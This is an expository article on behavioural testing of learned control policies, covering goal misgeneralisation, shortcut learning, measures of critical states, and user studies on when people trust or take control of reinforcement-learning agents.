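# Testing from behaviour whether a learned control policy has understood its task

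## Why a high score does not show that a policy has understood its task

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program to make a sequence of decisions. The program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the program observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Here, the policy is a neural network. Imitation learning also produces policies, by fitting a network to recorded demonstrations of the task. In both cases, the designers don't write the rule themselves, so they have to find out what rule the network learned.

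A policy can score well for reasons its designers did not intend, for instance by following a cue that happened to accompany the goal throughout training. A high score is still evidence of understanding, since a policy that wins nearly every game is not acting at random. Behavioural tests try to detect such unintended strategies by putting the policy into chosen situations and recording what it does.

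### States, rewards and returns

The agent is the thing that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. A state is a description of the environment at one moment, and an action is a move the agent can make in that state. After each action, the environment enters a new state and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state. Agents often observe only part of the state. For example, a robot in a maze may see only what is in front of it.

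Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from time $t$ as the sum of the rewards from then on, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, later rewards count for less, so reaching a goal quickly gives a higher return than reaching it slowly. The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Some training methods split the learner into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how good a state or an action is.

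The training distribution is the mix of situations an agent meets in training. In Murphy's example, a video game generates a new level for every episode, so the agent faces a series of different problems drawn from the same distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training or testing and those in deployment.

### A corridor with a coin

For example, suppose an agent starts in cell 3 of a five-cell corridor and can step left or right. Throughout training, a coin lies in cell 5. Stepping onto the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

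Suppose one policy, "go right", always steps right, and another, "go to the coin", steps towards the coin wherever it is. In training, both move to cell 4 for a reward of 0 and then to cell 5 for a reward of 1, so both have a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the highest possible. They choose the same action in every cell when the coin is in cell 5, so more testing with the coin there cannot distinguish them. If the coin is in cell 1 instead, "go to the coin" takes two steps left and again has a return of 0.9, while "go right" walks to the right-hand end and has a return of 0.

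The designers want the policy to reach the coin, so this is the intended goal. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy goal, which is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training (here exactly the same). The corridor with the coin in cell 1 is a distinguishing situation, where pursuing the two goals leads to different results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for such situations in generated environments.

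A situation can be new to a policy without being a distinguishing one:

| Start | Coin | Return of "go right" | Return of "go to the coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 3 | cell 5 (as in training) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| cell 1 | cell 5 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| cell 3 | cell 4 | 1 | 1 |
| cell 3 | cell 2 | 0 | 1 |
| cell 3 | cell 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Neither policy started from cell 1 in training, but a tester who varied only the starting cell could not tell which goal a policy pursues. Moving the coin to cell 4 would not reveal the goal either, because "go right" passes through that cell anyway.

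An average score can also hide the difference between "go right" and "go to the coin". Suppose one test episode in a hundred has the coin in cell 1 and the rest match training. "Go right" then averages 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, while "go to the coin" averages 0.9. Most people would attribute this one per cent shortfall to noise.

A return of 0 in a distinguishing situation can have more than one cause. A broken policy that shuffles back and forth between cells 2 and 3 would also earn 0 with the coin in cell 1. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the policy no longer does anything competent in the new situation. In goal misgeneralisation, it stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. For example, the paper's agent for the platform game CoinRun generally still ran to the end of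 the level when the coin had been moved elsewhere. To tell these failures apart, a tester needs the path the agent took as well as the return.

### What "understood" can mean

People may mean different things when they ask whether a policy has understood its task. The weakest meaning is that it scores well in situations like those of training. By that standard, "go right" has understood the corridor perfectly and there is nothing left to test. A stricter meaning is that the policy behaves correctly under changes that leave the task the same, so that it still fetches the coin when the coin is moved, the walls are repainted, or it starts from another cell. A still stricter one is that the policy acts for the right internal reasons, which requires the network to represent the coin's position and use that, rather than something correlated with it, to choose each step.

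A behavioural test measures a policy's score directly. It can also directly check whether the policy behaves correctly under changes, but only the changes somebody tries, and only once somebody has decided which changes leave the task the same. It cannot directly reveal the policy's internal reasons for acting. For example, a lookup table could store the correct step for each of the twenty pairs of agent cell and coin cell. It would make the same moves as a policy that follows "go to the coin", and no behavioural test in this corridor could distinguish it from a network that compares the two positions. Such a table would soon become impractical in a bigger world, so success across many varied situations is some indirect evidence of how a policy works inside.

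Looking inside the network does not easily show whether a policy has understood its task either. One common technique is the importance map, which marks the parts of an image that most influence a decision. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) point to maps that highlighted the ball and both paddles for a Pong-playing agent, although the agent located the ball by its opponent's paddle. They conclude that only altering the environment exposes this kind of reliance explicitly. "Only" is probably too strong, since importance maps are one technique among several, but the maps do not show how the network uses the parts they highlight.

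### Shortcuts, and failures that mislead

"Go right" is a simple example of a problem that is common in machine learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when shape no longer depended on position, because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape.

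At least three rules classify the original images correctly: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). Tests on images drawn from the same distribution cannot distinguish these rules, however many images the tester uses. The network also could not have worked out from its training data which rule its designers wanted. Which rule it learns depends on the rest of the set-up. Geirhos and colleagues note, for example, that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned the location rule.

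The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. In a similar case with animals, rats appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which they can barely see, until the researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint.

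Geirhos and colleagues also count it as a shortcut that a Tetris program learned to pause the game to avoid losing. In that case the designers' measure was wrong, because pausing scored well on it. In the corridor, by contrast, the reward is correct. Training fails to rule out "go right" because the training situations never penalise it, so changing the reward would not help.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore propose a rule of interpretation, adapted from an old maxim in animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the result. This rule guards against overestimating a policy. Testers can also underestimate a policy if it fails a test for reasons unrelated to what they wanted to know.

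*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. Two systems can perform alike for different reasons, as in the shortcut problem. They can also know the same things but perform differently because a superficial constraint limits one of them. For example, ignorance of gravity would explain why infants drop their toys, but poor control of their hands would explain it equally well. In experiments, infants stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised.

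Removing the suspected obstacle can also confirm that a failure was not due to that obstacle alone. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and he still did not learn its grammar.

The same problem arises in the corridor if the agent can see only its own cell and the cells to its right. With the coin in cell 1, it sees no coin, and walking right is a sensible way to look for one. The return of 0 then gives no evidence about which goal the policy pursues. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* makes a related point about AI evaluation in general, citing work by Hu and Frank in which a task's extra demands hid what a model could do.

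The distinction can be used to excuse failures. Firestone discusses image classifiers that relied on texture, so they labelled a cat with elephant skin an elephant. When researchers trained them on images in which texture was useless, they learned to rely on shape. Firestone interprets this to mean that such networks could have used shape but their training never required it. That seems right as a claim about what this kind of network can learn, but it is too generous as a judgement of one finished policy, because the retrained network is a different network and the original still relies on texture.

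### The common form of a behavioural test

Behavioural tests of a policy differ in their details, but in each one the tester chooses situations, runs or queries the policy in them, compares the result with a standard, and infers something about the policy.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the situations. Geirhos and colleagues say that a good test of generalisation should involve a clear shift away from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be hard for most current models. The third criterion is meant for people who build benchmarks, and a tester checking a single policy can ignore it. But every test needs an intended solution, because unfamiliarity alone is not enough. A corridor with no coin in it is unfamiliar, but no behaviour there would be right or wrong.

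Running a policy means playing out whole episodes and recording the path and the return. Querying it means presenting a single state and reading off the chosen action, the action probabilities, or the critic's estimates. A query takes less computation than a run, and it can cover states that the policy would rarely reach by itself. In the corridor, it is enough to make one query, with the agent in cell 3 and the coin in cell 1, and see whether the policy steps left. A query cannot show whether the policy would correct a bad step on the next move.

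The standard may be the best achievable return, and the shortfall from it is called regret. With the coin in cell 1, the regret of "go right" is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. The standard may instead be a person's judgement of the right action, the scores of people playing the same altered game, or a fixed rule for what counts as a fault, which software testers call a test oracle. The choice of standard can change the verdict. If the coin is in cell 2, a policy that steps right once before turning round to fetch it passes under the rule "the agent must reach the coin", but its return is 0.81 where 1 was possible, a regret of 0.19.

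Testers most easily claim too much when they infer understanding from a high score. If a policy fetches the coin from cell 1, it is not "go right", but it might still be "walk to whichever end of the corridor is nearer the coin", which earns 0.9 with the coin in cell 1 or cell 5. A tester can check for that rule by starting the agent in cell 1 with the coin in cell 2, where the rule leaves the agent at the wall with a return of 0 and "go to the coin" earns 1. A pass therefore excludes only the rules that would produce different behaviour from the intended one in the situations tested. A failure can be more decisive, because one episode in which the agent walks steadily away from a coin it could see is enough to show that the policy is not "go to the coin".

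## Finding the states where the choice of action matters most

A tester has to choose which states to query. The corridor has only twenty pairs of agent cell and coin cell, but a driving policy can meet far more situations than anyone could inspect. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) observe that in most states the policy's next action hardly matters. On an empty motorway, a car can speed up or slow down slightly, or drift a little to one side, and the journey ends in much the same way. But if the car in front brakes hard, the policy has to brake too. They call a state like this critical, and they propose showing people what a policy does in its critical states before anyone relies on it.

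### Entropy and action values

Huang and colleagues give two definitions of a critical state. One uses only the policy's action probabilities, through their entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln \pi(a|s)$$

With four actions, a policy that takes each with probability 0.25 has an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39, which is the maximum. A policy that takes one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has an entropy of about 0.17. By this definition, the critical states are those in which the entropy is below some threshold $t$:

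$$C_\pi = \{\,s \mid \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) < t\,\}$$

Low entropy means that the policy strongly prefers a few actions. For this to show that the choice matters, the policy must act more randomly in states where the choice matters little, and ordinary training gives it no reason to. Suppose the four actions in state A have values 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.87. The policy with the highest return always takes the first action, although it gains almost nothing from this. Its entropy is 0 in A and in every other state with a single best action, so all of these states count as critical.

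To avoid this, Huang and colleagues train their policies with soft actor-critic, a method that rewards randomness. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much a unit of entropy is worth. Where the actions have similar values, acting randomly costs little and earns the bonus. Where one action is much better than the rest, acting randomly costs more than the bonus is worth. In theory, the best policy for this objective takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q$ also counts future bonuses. If the values in state A are of this sort and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.30, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.22, and the entropy is 1.38, almost the maximum. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, the policy takes the first action practically every time and A looks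 critical again. A threshold on entropy therefore means little unless the tester knows how strongly training rewarded randomness.

The other definition uses the critic's estimates of the action values. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

$$C_\pi = \Big\{\,s \;\Big|\; \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar{Q}^\pi(s) > t\,\Big\}$$

Here $\bar{Q}^\pi(s)$ is the unweighted mean of the action values in state $s$. The difference is the expected loss from taking one random action instead of the best one. If the actions form a continuous range, the tester can divide it into discrete actions. Huang and colleagues, for example, split a car's steering range into 200 evenly spaced actions.

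They found the value-based definition more reliable, although they give no figures for the comparison. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit features of the environment, such as the clipping of actions, to collect the entropy bonus. For example, suppose a simulator treats any steering command beyond full left as full left. The policy can spread its commands widely beyond that limit and earn the bonus while the car turns full left every time. The entropy is high even if turning left is essential, so the tester would miss a critical state.

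*CARL* (2025), a method for training agents on tasks with many steps, instead treats high entropy as the sign of a critical state, on the grounds that several actions look plausible there and the best one is hard to identify. *DiVeR* (2026) applies a similar idea to vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. It samples several candidate movements and measures how much their representations inside the network differ. These representations differ little while the arm moves through free space and more just before a grasp.

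This doesn't necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues. If training rewarded randomness, a spread of choices suggests that the actions are about equally good. Otherwise, it more likely reflects uncertainty about which action is best. So a tester who doesn't know how a policy was trained can't tell from its entropy alone which states are critical.

### How the choice of measure changes the list

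*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) measures a state's importance as the largest action value minus the smallest. The measure comes from research on when a teacher should advise a learning agent. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) still describes it as a way to locate critical states.

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, use the variance of the action values instead. Their reasoning starts from the return, which is uncertain before the agent acts. Fixing the action removes some of that uncertainty, and the average amount it removes is the importance of the state. This amount works out as

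$$SI(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{a}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

with every action counted as equally likely. They tested the measure in a maze of 121 cells, where a column of cliffs had a single gap. Importance was highest in the gap, where a step up or down ends the episode with a reward of −1.

The three value-based measures can be compared on state A and two others:

| State | Action values | Largest minus mean | Largest minus smallest | Variance |
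|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00015 |
| B | 0.9, −1, −1, −1 | 1.425 | 1.9 | 0.677 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −1 | 0.475 | 1.9 | 0.677 |

With a threshold of 0.5 on either difference, B is critical and A is not. C is critical by largest minus smallest but not by largest minus mean. The variance is the same in B and C, because one good action among three bad ones gives the same spread as one bad action among three good ones. Entropy can separate them, since with $\alpha$ at 0.1 it is close to 0 in B and about 1.10 in C.

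*Know your Trajectory* (2025) argues that a state with several good actions is less critical than one where a single action is decisively better, which is a reason to leave C off the list. That seems right if the tester wants to find where the policy must choose precisely. But if the tester is looking for disastrous choices, C is worth querying too, because one of its actions is as bad as any action in B.

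The number of actions also matters. Suppose 199 of 200 steering angles have value 0.9 and the last has value −1. The largest value minus the mean is then only 0.0095, so this measure would almost never detect a single catastrophic action. The largest minus the smallest is still 1.9, but this measure can mark too many states as important. Amir and Amir concede that it may not make sense with many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. For example, a car can nearly always swerve off the road, so nearly every state would look important.

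None of these measures reflects how good a state is. The best action in A is worth as much as the best action in B, but A is not critical. In the corridor with the coin in cell 5, cell 4 is the best place to stand, because stepping right earns 1. Stepping left still earns 0.81, since the agent can turn round and come back, so the largest action value is only 0.095 above the mean. A state in which all four actions have value −1 is not critical either, because the choice of action makes no difference.

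Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, show that criticality, as measured by action values, differs from danger. A car following another at a safe distance, with cars on both sides, is in a critical state because changing lane or accelerating would cause a collision, but it is in no danger as long as it holds its speed. If a collision is already unavoidable, all the actions have similar values, so the state is not critical.

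### Labels, videos and random actions

To find dangerous states, Du and Driggs-Campbell had people label states as dangerous or not. They trained a network on these labels to estimate how likely a new state is to be dangerous and how uncertain that estimate is. The network's input includes the actions of the surrounding cars, so its estimates do not depend only on what the driving policy observes.

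They used the network to guide a search for crashes in a motorway simulator and measured the share of each crash episode that broke a set of formal safety rules. In one of two starting configurations, the median share rose from 21% with a search guided by the distance to the car ahead to 32% with the network. Guiding the search by the largest action value minus the mean gave only a slight increase. This is some evidence that human labels are better for finding danger, but a tester cannot tell from a "dangerous" label whether the policy's choice could still change the outcome.

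Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, identify critical states without labels or action values. They train one network to predict an episode's return from its video, with no record of the actions. A second network, the detector, gives every frame a weight between 0 and 1. They train the detector to keep the total weight small while making the weighted frames sufficient to predict the return and the remaining frames useless for predicting it.

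In a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, the detector's weights matched hand-labelled critical states with an F1 score of about 80% (F1 counts both misses and false alarms). In Pong, the researchers disturbed the policy's actions in the 30 states the detector ranked highest, and the win rate fell by about 78 percentage points. The detector had learned from that same policy. On policies trained from different random seeds, disturbing the states it ranked highest reduced the win rate by only 31 points, while disturbing 30 frames chosen at random reduced it by 63. With a detector trained on videos of several policies, the win rate fell by 85 points.

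Such a detector therefore needs varied training videos. It also measures something slightly different from the importance of a choice, because a frame can predict the return even when the agent has nothing left to decide. For example, once the ball in Pong has passed the paddle, the point is lost whatever the policy does. The disturbance test partly guards against this, since disturbing actions in such frames would not lower the return.

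Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a standard against which to check the cheaper measures. They define true criticality as the expected fall in return if $n$ random actions in a row replace the policy's own:

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

Here $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with its actions replaced for $n$ steps from time $t$, and $R_\gamma$ is the return from time $t$. To estimate the expected loss in return, a program saves the simulator's state at time $t$ and lets the policy continue. It then reloads that state many times, each time taking $n$ random actions before handing control back to the policy, and averages the loss relative to the uninterrupted run.

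When $n$ is 1 and the policy always takes its highest-valued action, true criticality equals the largest action value minus the mean, if the values are accurate. Huang and colleagues' value-based definition therefore estimates the loss from a single mistake. It can miss a state in which one bad steering command is harmless but ten in a row would put the car in a ditch.

Grushin and colleagues point out that easily computed measures both miss critical states and raise false alarms, and that earlier evaluations tended to ignore the misses. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports significant noise in the relation between such measures and true criticality. The measures can still help in deciding which states to check first. Grushin and colleagues used one to estimate how many random actions an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider could tolerate at each moment. The 5%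 of moments with the lowest estimates contained 47% of the agent's losses, so someone who checked only those moments would still miss more than half of the losses.

### Choosing a short list

A threshold can leave thousands of states, many of them nearly identical. For a driving policy, Huang and colleagues reduced them to ten:

1. They ran the policy for 10,000 timesteps and computed the criticality of each state.
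2. They kept the most critical 10%, which is 1,000 states.
3. They sorted these into ten clusters of similar states with k-means++, a standard clustering method. To judge similarity, they compared the outputs of the policy network's last hidden layer.
4. They took the most critical state from each cluster and showed people what the policy did there.

The clustering prevents ten versions of the same overtaking manoeuvre from filling the list, but it relies on the policy's own features. If the network has learned to ignore pedestrians, a road with a pedestrian and the same road without one may fall into one cluster, and the tester will see only one of them. Taking the top 10% also produces a list even when no state is critical. In the corridor with the coin in cell 5, the agent can undo any wrong step, but the procedure would still return some states.

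Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, selects short clips because a single state may mean little without its context. In their experiments, an agent played 50 games of Pac-Man while the algorithm kept a list of the five most important states so far. Each clip showed 40 consecutive states, ten of them after the important one. To keep the clips apart, the algorithm ignored the next 50 states after adding one to the list, so it could miss an even more important one among them.

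A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state on the list and replaces the listed state if the new one is more important. Less important states can then stay on the list if they differ from the others.

### Where the selection fails

If a policy is deterministic, its entropy is 0 everywhere, so the entropy-based definition marks every state as critical. The value-based definition still works if training produced a critic, but imitation learning often doesn't produce one. Without a critic, a tester with a simulator can estimate true criticality directly by inserting random actions, but this takes many more runs.

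A critic can also be wrong. Amir and Amir suggest that their less trained agents may have judged importance badly because their action values were less accurate. For example, suppose "go right" has a critic that learned its values with the coin in cell 5, and those values don't depend on where the coin is. If the coin is now in cell 1 and the agent is in cell 2, stepping left would earn 1 and stepping right would earn 0, so largest minus mean is really 0.5. The critic still estimates 0.81 for stepping right and 0.656 for stepping left, which gives a difference of only 0.077. The state would probably not be on the list, although the policy's mistake would show there. Langosco and colleagues found a critic in CoinRun that had learned to assign value to the wrong thing, so the problem also occurs outside toy examples.

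The list also leaves out states the policy never visits, because the 10,000 timesteps come from its own runs. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using a model of the environment that contains every state and the probability of every transition. For each action in a state, the method computes the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve after taking it. It ranks states by the largest difference in this probability between two actions, then queries the policy in the highest-ranked states. The ranking also works for deterministic policies because it does not use the policy's action probabilities or values.

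The program then holds the policy's answers fixed in the model and recomputes the ranking. It also calculates how safe the policy would be if it made the worst possible choice in every state not yet queried. If the policy would still be safe enough, the program has proved it safe from that starting state, provided the model is correct. But such a model isn't available for real roads. For very large models, Pranger and colleagues offer a version that tests only some of the states in each cluster, and they acknowledge that it can miss unsafe behaviour.

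The hardest problem to avoid is that the list of critical states depends on the policy's own estimates, which may be wrong about which states matter. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car whose policy has not learned that stopping at a red light is critical. If the critic assigns similar values to stopping and driving on, red lights will not appear on the list, and a tester who sees ten sensible decisions may not notice the omission. The tester can reduce this risk by writing down the situations that ought to be critical before looking at the list, then checking what the policy does in any that are missing.

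## What people can judge from a policy's critical states

A list of critical states only helps if the person reading it draws the right conclusions. Huang and colleagues assume that she knows the task well and has her own view of which states are critical. They call her set of critical states $C_h$ and the policy's set $C_\pi$. A program cannot compare the two sets, because nobody can write down $C_h$ in full and two people may disagree about it. Instead, she looks at what the policy does in a sample of $C_\pi$ and checks it against her own judgement.

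A person reviewing the policy's critical states, $C_\pi$, may find a false alarm, which is a state she does not consider critical. For example, a self-driving car may treat slowing down as critical when the car ahead is far away. She may notice an omission, which is a state she considers critical that is missing from $C_\pi$. Or she may agree that a state is critical but see the policy take the wrong action there. Huang and colleagues think any of these can justify refusing to deploy the policy. A wrong action shows directly that the policy makes a mistake where mistakes have serious consequences. False alarms and omissions are less direct evidence, but Huang and colleagues take them as signs that the policy has failed to learn something fundamental about the task.

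In one example, a self-driving car's critical states are red lights, a pedestrian on a crossing and an empty crossing. One person refuses to ride because she sees no reason to treat an empty crossing as critical. Another accepts the ride but prepares to take over if somebody steps into the road away from a crossing, because the set of critical states, $C_\pi$, doesn't include that situation.

### When to take control

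If she deploys the policy and supervises it, every state it meets falls into one of three cases:

- $s \notin C_h$: she does not consider the state critical, so she leaves the policy alone.
- $s \in C_h$ and $s \in C_\pi$: she has already approved what the policy does in such states, so she trusts it.
- $s \in C_h$ and $s \notin C_\pi$: she considers the state critical but the policy does not, so she takes control immediately.

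Someone who had not seen the policy's critical states could not tell when to trust it in a state she considers critical. She would either take over needlessly or leave the policy alone when it was about to fail.

The rule requires her to know whether the current state belongs to $C_\pi$, but she has seen only about ten examples. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that she must generalise correctly from these. This may be hard even with many more examples. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites earlier research in which people learned to anticipate an agent's actions after seeing enough of them, but could never fully anticipate some behaviours.

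A policy may also act correctly in a state missing from its critical states. Suppose a critic values braking at 0.50 and driving on at 0.48, so the state does not look critical. A policy that always takes the highest-valued action would still brake every time, while one trained with soft actor-critic at $\alpha = 0.1$ would brake only about 55% of the time. Taking control is therefore sensible with the kind of policy Huang and colleagues trained, but may be unnecessary with a deterministic one.

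### Wrong actions in Pong

Huang and colleagues recruited 72 people online to test how they respond to each kind of error. The game was Pong, where a state is critical if the ball has almost reached the policy's paddle. The researchers assembled sets of critical states by hand so that each set contained at most one error. One set was correct, one had an omission, one had a wrong action, and two had a false alarm, one weak and one clear. A sixth group of participants saw no states and learned only that the policy won 95% of the time.

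Participants then rated whether they trusted the policy, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help. They also said whether they would take control in each of six states, including two that they had generally agreed were critical.

The wrong action made all three ratings significantly worse than the correct set did (p < 0.0001). It also made people significantly more likely to take control in one weakly critical state. Omissions and false alarms did not significantly change the ratings. People who saw these errors tended to take control more often in the two critical states, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11).

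Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. The study also averaged only 12 people per condition, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result raises a concern about the method, because an omission can be the only sign that the policy has not learned which states matter.

Almost half of the people who saw the correct set still chose to take control in the critical states, although they had seen the policy act correctly in similar ones. People who knew only the win rate chose to take control somewhat more often, so seeing correct behaviour may have reassured some people. But many did not follow the rule of trusting the policy in states they had already checked.

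### Two driving policies with similar crash rates

The second study used critical states from trained policies. Huang and colleagues trained one motorway driving policy for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000. The better policy crashed once per 700 timesteps on average and the worse one once per 640. Both crashed often, partly because they could only steer and the cars around them drove more slowly, which made many crashes unavoidable. But the worse policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one handled.

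The researchers divided 60 people into three groups, and everyone judged both policies. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another watched each policy drive for a minute, and the third saw what each policy did in randomly chosen states. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine test states, seven of them critical.

Only the people who had seen critical states took control significantly more from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also tended to rate the better policy higher on trust, but the differences were not statistically significant. They agreed significantly more with the better policy about which states were critical (p = 0.01).

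This is the best evidence that critical states can help people distinguish policies with similar scores. However, the analysis combined all seven critical test states, so it shows that people were more wary of the worse policy in general, not that they knew where it would fail. People who had seen critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy. That is good if the policy can handle the situation, but the worse policy fails in two of the test states.

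### Choosing between agents from short videos

Other researchers have asked people to compare agents after watching summaries of their behaviour. Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, and the agents scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus each time they picked the better agent.

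In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice with HIGHLIGHTS summaries were about 12 times as high as with clips from the beginning of play and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early in the game. One participant predicted that the best agent's game would end first because of its risky turns.

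The second experiment, with 48 people, tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that selects more varied clips. It helped most in the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to agents that use deep neural networks. People who saw important states did better at choosing the better agent and describing its strategy than people who saw random states. Adding importance maps made no significant difference in most cases.

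Choosing the better of two agents is easier than deciding whether either is good enough, but it can be harder than these experiments suggest. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents will probably share many important states. If they act alike in those states, their summaries may look alike even if one agent is much better overall. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) notes that when several agents work together, showing each one's most likely sequence of tasks separately may also mislead, because those sequences combined may not be what the team is most likely to do.

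One way around this is to select situations in which two policies differ. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct an agent that collected coloured balls in a grid and avoided lava. After each round of corrections, a program proposed a new policy, and most participants chose whether to adopt it. Some saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had just corrected the agent, and others saw them on a board chosen to maximise the difference in score.

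When the new policy was worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the high-contrast board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the original board. The researchers had told participants that updates could make the agent worse, but many apparently still assumed that their corrections had helped. The method is limited as a test because a tester who can calculate the scores needed to find a high-contrast board could also use them to compare the policies directly.

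A language model can also do some of the interpretation. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into text and asked a language model to summarise the policy. Participants preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and identified agents from them at least as well. The summaries also agreed substantially with those of six experts. In one summary, the model wrote that an agent that had to avoid moving obstacles sometimes took needless turns when the obstacles were close together. A viewer might not notice this pattern in five clips. But a summary covers only the sampled episodes, and a language model can describe patterns that are not there.

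### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

In most of these studies, people judged a policy in the kind of situation the examples came from. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict what happens when the agent starts somewhere else.

Frost and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal in an environment with four connected rooms, starting from the top-left room. Such an agent may take nearly the same route every time, and then no selection from its own runs will show what it does in the other rooms. So they let the agent run and paused it at a random point. A second policy steered it to a new state, and the original policy took over again from there. They call the result a counterfactual trajectory, because it shows what the policy would do from that state. Every state chosen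 this way is reachable, which placing the agent at random would not guarantee.

Each participant watched ten clips of either random states, critical states (those with the lowest entropy) or counterfactual trajectories. In one task, they saw the agent in a different room and had to pick its real behaviour from three videos. In the other, they predicted whether it would reach the goal from a given state.

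| Clips shown | Recognising behaviour (people) | Predicting success (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Random states | 0.04 (10) | 0.63 (19) |
| Critical states | 0.15 (10) | 0.64 (17) |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 0.36 (10) | 0.69 (21) |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33 in the recognition task. The people who saw random or critical states did much worse than that, so the clips misled them. The agent typically succeeded from its training room and failed from the new one, and one of the two false videos showed an agent that always succeeded. Many people probably chose that video because they had only seen the agent do well. Frost and colleagues observed informally that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere.

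Counterfactual trajectories were significantly better than the other clips in this task, but they only raised people's accuracy to about the level of guessing. In the other task, the differences were not statistically significant, and all three groups may have done worse than someone who always predicted failure. Frost and colleagues used two policies, each of which could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so always predicting failure would have been right about 75% of the time if the questions covered the rooms evenly.

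The recognition task had ten people per group, too few for the exact accuracies to be reliable. Frost and colleagues also used a simple grid and a hand-written exploring policy that could reach every part of it. But critical states failed because the clips never showed the agent in the room where the test took place, and that problem does not depend on the sample size.

### Working out what the agent is trying to do

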